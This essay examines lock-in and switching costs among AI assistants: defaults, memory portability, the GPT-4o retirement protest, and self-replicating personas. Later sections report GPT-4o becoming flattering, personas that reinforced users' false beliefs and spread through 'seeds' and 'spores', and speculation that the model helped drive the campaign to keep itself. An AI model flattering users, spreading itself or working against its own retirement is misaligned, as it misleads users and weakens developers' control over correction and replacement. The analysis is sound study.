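New customers have nothing to move, so they can choose the better assistant. If everyone starts with the worse assistant and newcomers replace a fifth of all customers each year, the worse assistant still has 51% of the market after three years and 33% after five. Lock-in slows selection for useful information in this case but doesn't stop it.

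The developer of the worse assistant could try to win newcomers by giving away three months of a $100-a-month subscription. The $300 saving is more than the $240 that the better assistant's answers would add in the first year. Once the newcomers have settled in, the developer can raise the price, a pattern that Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. But the developer of the better assistant can win by offering the same discount, so competition for new customers can work as well as ordinary competition. Farrell and Klemperer think it usually works less well, partly because sellers spend on wasteful marketing and make less effort to win each other's existing customers.

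Switching costs can also help small rivals. If a developer with many locked-in customers has to charge everyone the same price, it tends to keep that price high. New customers then go to cheaper competitors, and the developer's large market share tends to shrink.

### Early luck

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies markets in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Early chance events can then decide which technology wins, and the winner isn't necessarily the most efficient.

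Suppose each user of an assistant makes it worth $1 a month more to everyone else who uses it. Half of new users are writers, who would get $20 a month more value from Assistant A than from Assistant B if the two were equally popular. The other half are programmers, who would get $10 a month more value from B. Users arrive in random order and never leave. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, programmers choose it too, and once B is more than 20 ahead, so do writers. A is better on average, but B takes over the market 34% of the time.

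Spulber, an economist, disputes that markets get locked in to technologies this way. A product that keeps its lead may simply be better, and people who would all gain from switching have a reason to coordinate, for example through an employer that switches all its staff at once. Some well-known examples are also ambiguous. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile, uses Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista to illustrate markets where the winner "need not be the best". But Facebook and Google both started later than the companies they beat, so an early lead did not protect those companies.

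Arthur's mechanism is probably weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because a person can get good tax advice from an assistant that nobody else uses. The mechanism matters more if developers use people's conversations to improve their models, or if other companies write add-ons only for the most popular assistant.

### What retention can reveal

High retention can result from merit, lock-in or both. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, most groups of new users shrank quickly in 2025. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. These models may have been the first to do some job well enough, after which developers built their software around them. If so, people came because of the models' merit,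 but some may have stayed because of lock-in. People who try a model early may also be more committed users in general.

Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again as people returned. Their return is better evidence of merit than if they had never left, because the difficulty of leaving can't explain why they came back. Coming back may even have taken effort.

### Defaults and bundles

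Changing a phone's default assistant may take only a minute, but an owner who never thinks about changing it will keep it. Suppose 70% of owners never compare assistants, and 80% of the rest switch to a better rival. The default assistant still keeps 76% of owners, even though most of those who compared the two rejected it.

Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI features in 53 existing apps and programs. They note that Galaxy S25 phones came with Google's Gemini, which opens with a long press on the power button. WhatsApp's search bar, which people had used to find contacts and conversations, now also led to Meta's assistant. Snapchat kept its assistant above all other chats, and users couldn't remove it. The researchers mainly looked at apps they used themselves and didn't measure how often people used the features, so the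 study doesn't show how much use these placements produced.

A company that bundles an assistant with another product chooses the assistant for its users. Meta owns WhatsApp, for instance, so it has little reason to put a competitor's assistant in WhatsApp's search bar, even if that assistant is more accurate.

### An assistant that knows its user's work

Some lock-in comes from useful information. After two years with an accountant, an AI assistant may have notes on which clients pay late, how she words her letters and which of its mistakes she has corrected. The notes improve its answers, and she would lose them by leaving. A firm might instead stay with a product because no other product can read its templates. A developer's retention figures would look the same in both cases.

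Portability, the ability to take one's data elsewhere, would separate the two. Suppose $240 of the $300 cost of moving comes from teaching a new assistant about the user's work. If users could take the old assistant's notes with them, moving would cost only $60. Users who look 12 months ahead would then start to leave once a rival was worth over $5 a month more to them. The old assistant could still keep them by learning about their work better than rivals do, but no longer by having the only copy of what it had learned.

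*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) likewise predicts that stored memory will raise switching costs and concentrate markets, and that portability will weaken both effects. The paper is theoretical and presents no data. Portability might also give developers less reason to build good memory features, because rivals could use the results for free. But developers would still have some reason to build them, because good notes improve an assistant's answers from the start.

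### What it takes to move

The computing charge for moving a conversation is a minor obstacle to leaving. Providers cache long conversations, which means they store the processed text temporarily so they don't have to process it all again for every message. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending a conversation to a new provider cost 13 times as much as continuing it from the original provider's cache when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and 26 times as much when it was 200,000. But sending the same history to the original provider without a cache would have cost nearly twice what the new provider charged. The new provider also cached the text after the first message, so the charge would mainly deter people who switch back and forth.

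The content can be harder to move. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), an article by the AI tools company Earendil, lists parts of a session that only the original provider can read. They include encrypted reasoning, compressed versions of earlier conversation, and web pages that the model saw but the customer didn't. A customer can save the transcript and still lack information that another model would need to continue the work.

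Readable notes can also lose value when a different model uses them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) had two models, Llama and Qwen, take notes on 48 histories and then answer questions from their own notes or each other's.

| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy with them | Qwen's accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38% | 34% |
| Qwen | 48% | 47% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so the quality of the notes mattered more than which model had written them. Someone who moved from Llama to Qwen would bring Llama's poorer notes and might blame Qwen for the results. When both models stored facts in the same fixed structure, swapping memories changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy was also much higher, at about 85% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. Other structures may not transfer as well.

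ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no shared format for their memories, according to *Memory Canonicalization* (2026). Their developers use a simpler way to transfer them. Anthropic's import feature, for example, is just a prompt (Willison, 2026). *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells new users to paste this prompt, which asks for everything an assistant remembers about them, into their old assistant and then paste the answer into Claude. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

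Gemini also accepts such lists, along with complete chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the import feature is not available for work or school accounts, or to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files and that most major chatbots let users download their conversations.

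Developers gain customers through import and lose them through export, so import will probably improve faster. A list that the old assistant writes may also be incomplete, and the user may not notice what is missing until the new assistant gets something wrong.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model can make it hard to replace even if they keep access to their data. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users could still read their old chats, but many wrote under the hashtag #Keep4o that they had lost a friend or a trusted colleague. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, then permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

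Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count towards two categories.

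| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Shared history, the part that export tools can preserve, belonged to the least common of these categories, so better export tools would probably not have satisfied most of the campaigners. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai also found few stories of people moving to another service, and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model.

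The campaign reflected both merit and lock-in. Preferring GPT-4o's style is a reason to use it regardless of how hard it is to leave, whereas grief over a lost companion is part of what makes leaving hard. Users also described later models as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and disputes it in its title. An update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, so users' fondness for it is weak evidence that it helped them.

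These posts came from people who felt strongly enough to campaign. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by late January. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because people without a paid subscription couldn't choose it. But it suggests that most users accepted the newer models or didn't care enough to change the setting.

Protest thus helped to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. It may have had a more lasting effect on other models. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth. Traits that made one model popular can therefore carry over to its successors after it is retired. According to Wu, developers could also still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which stays fixed like the locked copies in Harris's model.

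### Personas that spread through their users

Some users have tried to spread a chatbot's persona as well as keep it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through at least hundreds of accounts, mainly on Reddit. From April 2025, many people, mostly users of GPT-4o, reported that they had "awakened" a persona, which typically wrote about spirals and its own consciousness. Some published "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Others made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

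These cases show that personas can reproduce with human help and outlast the product they began in, but not that selection shaped them. Selection would require some seeds to spread more than others because of features they pass on. The personas could instead resemble each other because GPT-4o tended to produce that kind of character. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, which fits a common origin in the model better than descent from a few successful seeds. Activity also declined after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

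Lopez judges most of the cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, but thinks the personas mostly didn't intend harm. The essay also speculates that GPT-4o's return in August 2025 may have been more than luck, since the model had inspired the campaign that saved it. Wu and Lai studied public posts, not private chats, so their data can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to protest.

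One commenter objected that comparing the personas to parasites leaves out what their users believe, since people who think a conscious being needs help will naturally pass on its messages. Lopez replied that good intentions in the host don't stop something from being a parasite. Both could be right about how the texts spread. If appeals for help make readers more likely to repost a seed, seeds with such appeals should become more common, whether or not any conscious being needs help.

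*Persona Parasitology*, a reply by Raymond Douglas, argues that the replicator is a pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms people. Douglas expects the amount of harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship depends on the user still being able to function, so selection should make it milder. A pattern that spreads through public posts can do more harm. One that spreads through the training data of future models can do the most, because it can keep spreading without the user once the text is online.

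Douglas predicted that strong selection would produce distinct variants, each specialised for one of these routes, within about a year. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, although a small population might not have gone through enough rounds of copying for differences to appear. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know which seeds people had copied from which, and how many new chats each seed had started. Lopez's collection of cases doesn't include this information, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a pattern that spread because it was good at spreading from one that GPT-4o kept producing from scratch.
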